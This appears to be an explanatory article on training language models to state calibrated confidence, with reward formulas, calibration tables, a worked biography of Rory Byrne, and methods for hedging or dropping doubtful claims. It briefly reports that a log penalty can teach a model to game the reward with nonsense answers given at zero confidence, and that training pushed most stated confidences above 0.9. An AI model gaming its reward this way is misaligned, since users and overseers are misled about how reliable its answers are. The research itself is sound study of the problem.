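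reward = log(probability the reader gives to the right answer)

With 5% on Blur, the reward is about −3.0. A paragraph that left the reader undecided between the two bands would earn −0.7. Suppose that, on questions like this, the model's favourite answer is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%. The average rewards would be:

| Reader's forecast | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 90% favourite, 10% second choice | −0.98 |
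| 60% favourite, 40% second choice | −0.67 |
| 50% each | −0.69 |

The model does best when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. Damani and colleagues later found that a logarithmic penalty can teach a model to give nonsense answers with zero confidence. That strategy fails here because a nonsense paragraph would lead the reader to assign almost no probability to the right answer.

Band and colleagues report these calibration errors:

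| Test | After fine-tuning (step 3) | After reinforcement learning (step 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, human readers | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| Trivia, simulated reader | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Biographies, single claims | 0.301 | 0.266 |

The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the forecasts depended on the text. On trivia, the model was at least as accurate as a version trained only to be correct, and much better calibrated. Human readers benefited too, even though the training had used only a simulated reader.

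The biographies were a harder test because the model had not been trained to write them. It wrote about 500 people with Wikipedia pages, and Claude 2 checked each claim and converted the model's hedges into probabilities. After the full training, the model's stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 27 percentage points on average. More claims were true than in biographies from the version trained only for correctness, but the calibrated models tended to make less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

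One biography was of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer born in South Africa. The version trained only for correctness called him British without hedging. The calibrated version hedged "British" with "I believe" and expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. His birthplace was the right detail to hedge, since neither country was correct.

Other hedges in the same biography were less useful. The model gave 50% confidence to the claim that Byrne had designed cars for "Williams, Benetton, and Lotus". He did work for Benetton, but a single percentage for three teams doesn't show which one is right. The model also gave 90% confidence to the claim that he had won several design awards, including the Loeb Award, but that is a prize for business journalism.

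### A separate confidence for every claim

More recent methods attach a number to each part of an answer. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) splits an answer into single claims, so the claim about each of Byrne's three teams could get its own confidence score.

Liu and Wang first rewarded the model both for making true claims and for stating suitable confidence. This worked for Damani and colleagues on short answers, but in long answers the trained model gave about 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9. Liu and Wang offer two explanations. As the model improved, most of its claims became true, so high confidence everywhere was usually rewarded. The training also compared whole answers that made different claims, and those differences affected the reward more than the confidence scores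 did.

They therefore trained the two skills separately:

1. Another model corrects the confidence scores in an answer and leaves its claims unchanged. The main model learns to prefer the corrected version, which differs only in its treatment of confidence.
2. Reinforcement learning then rewards true claims but does not directly adjust the words and numbers that express confidence.

In the second stage, each true claim earns 0.4 points and each false one loses 0.6. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true.

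These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 45.7% | 65.9% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| LongFact (broader topics) | 74.5% | 90.2% | 0.59 | 0.67 |

After training, the biographies were much more accurate, but the confidence scores were no better at separating true claims from false ones, and calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19. The comparison is a little unfair to the trained model because the "before" figures use the probabilities of the words the model wrote before training, which readers never see. The trained model states its confidence to the reader, and that stated confidence is about as informative as the hidden probabilities.

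A small language model can also learn from its training text to mark uncertainty in a way that roughly tracks its accuracy. *It's All Training* (2026) trained four models on artificial examples of reasoning that marked claims as certain or uncertain. In three of them, answers were less accurate when most of the markers in the reasoning expressed uncertainty. One of the three, with 350 million parameters, had an accuracy of 25% on those answers and 35% on answers with mostly confident markers. These results are for whole answers, so they don't show whether the markers were on the right claims.

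### What to do with a doubtful claim

A model that has a confidence for each claim still needs a rule for what to show the reader. Liu and Wang's system drops claims below a chosen threshold and prints the confidence beside the rest. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), a model lists the facts it is certain of and can end with "Unsure from here". Either approach could keep a false birthplace out of the answer, but it could also remove a correct guess.

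*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) rewrites doubtful claims in vaguer terms. "Born in Hamilton, Ontario" might become "born in Ontario" if all the model's guesses were in that province. According to *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), this can work better than removing the claims.

With any of these systems, a developer could use the same scores to hedge the doubtful claim instead of hiding it, writing "possibly in Hamilton" and leaving the profession unhedged. The reader would then see the guess and know that it is uncertain.

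The confidence scores that newer models report may already be a useful starting point. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash for five claims about each of 20 people and its confidence in each claim. Its average confidence was 0.92 for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for the five that Wikipedia contradicted. The scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.88, but five false claims are too few for a reliable estimate. The gap between the averages was also small, and a reader would probably trust a claim marked 83%.

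The study also found a problem with automatic fact-checking. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those judgements when they checked by hand. Such mistakes matter most when a model makes few errors, because false alarms can then outnumber real errors. *LoGU* and Liu and Wang's method both use automatic checks to decide which claims a model should doubt, so applying them to a more accurate model could teach it to doubt facts it had right.
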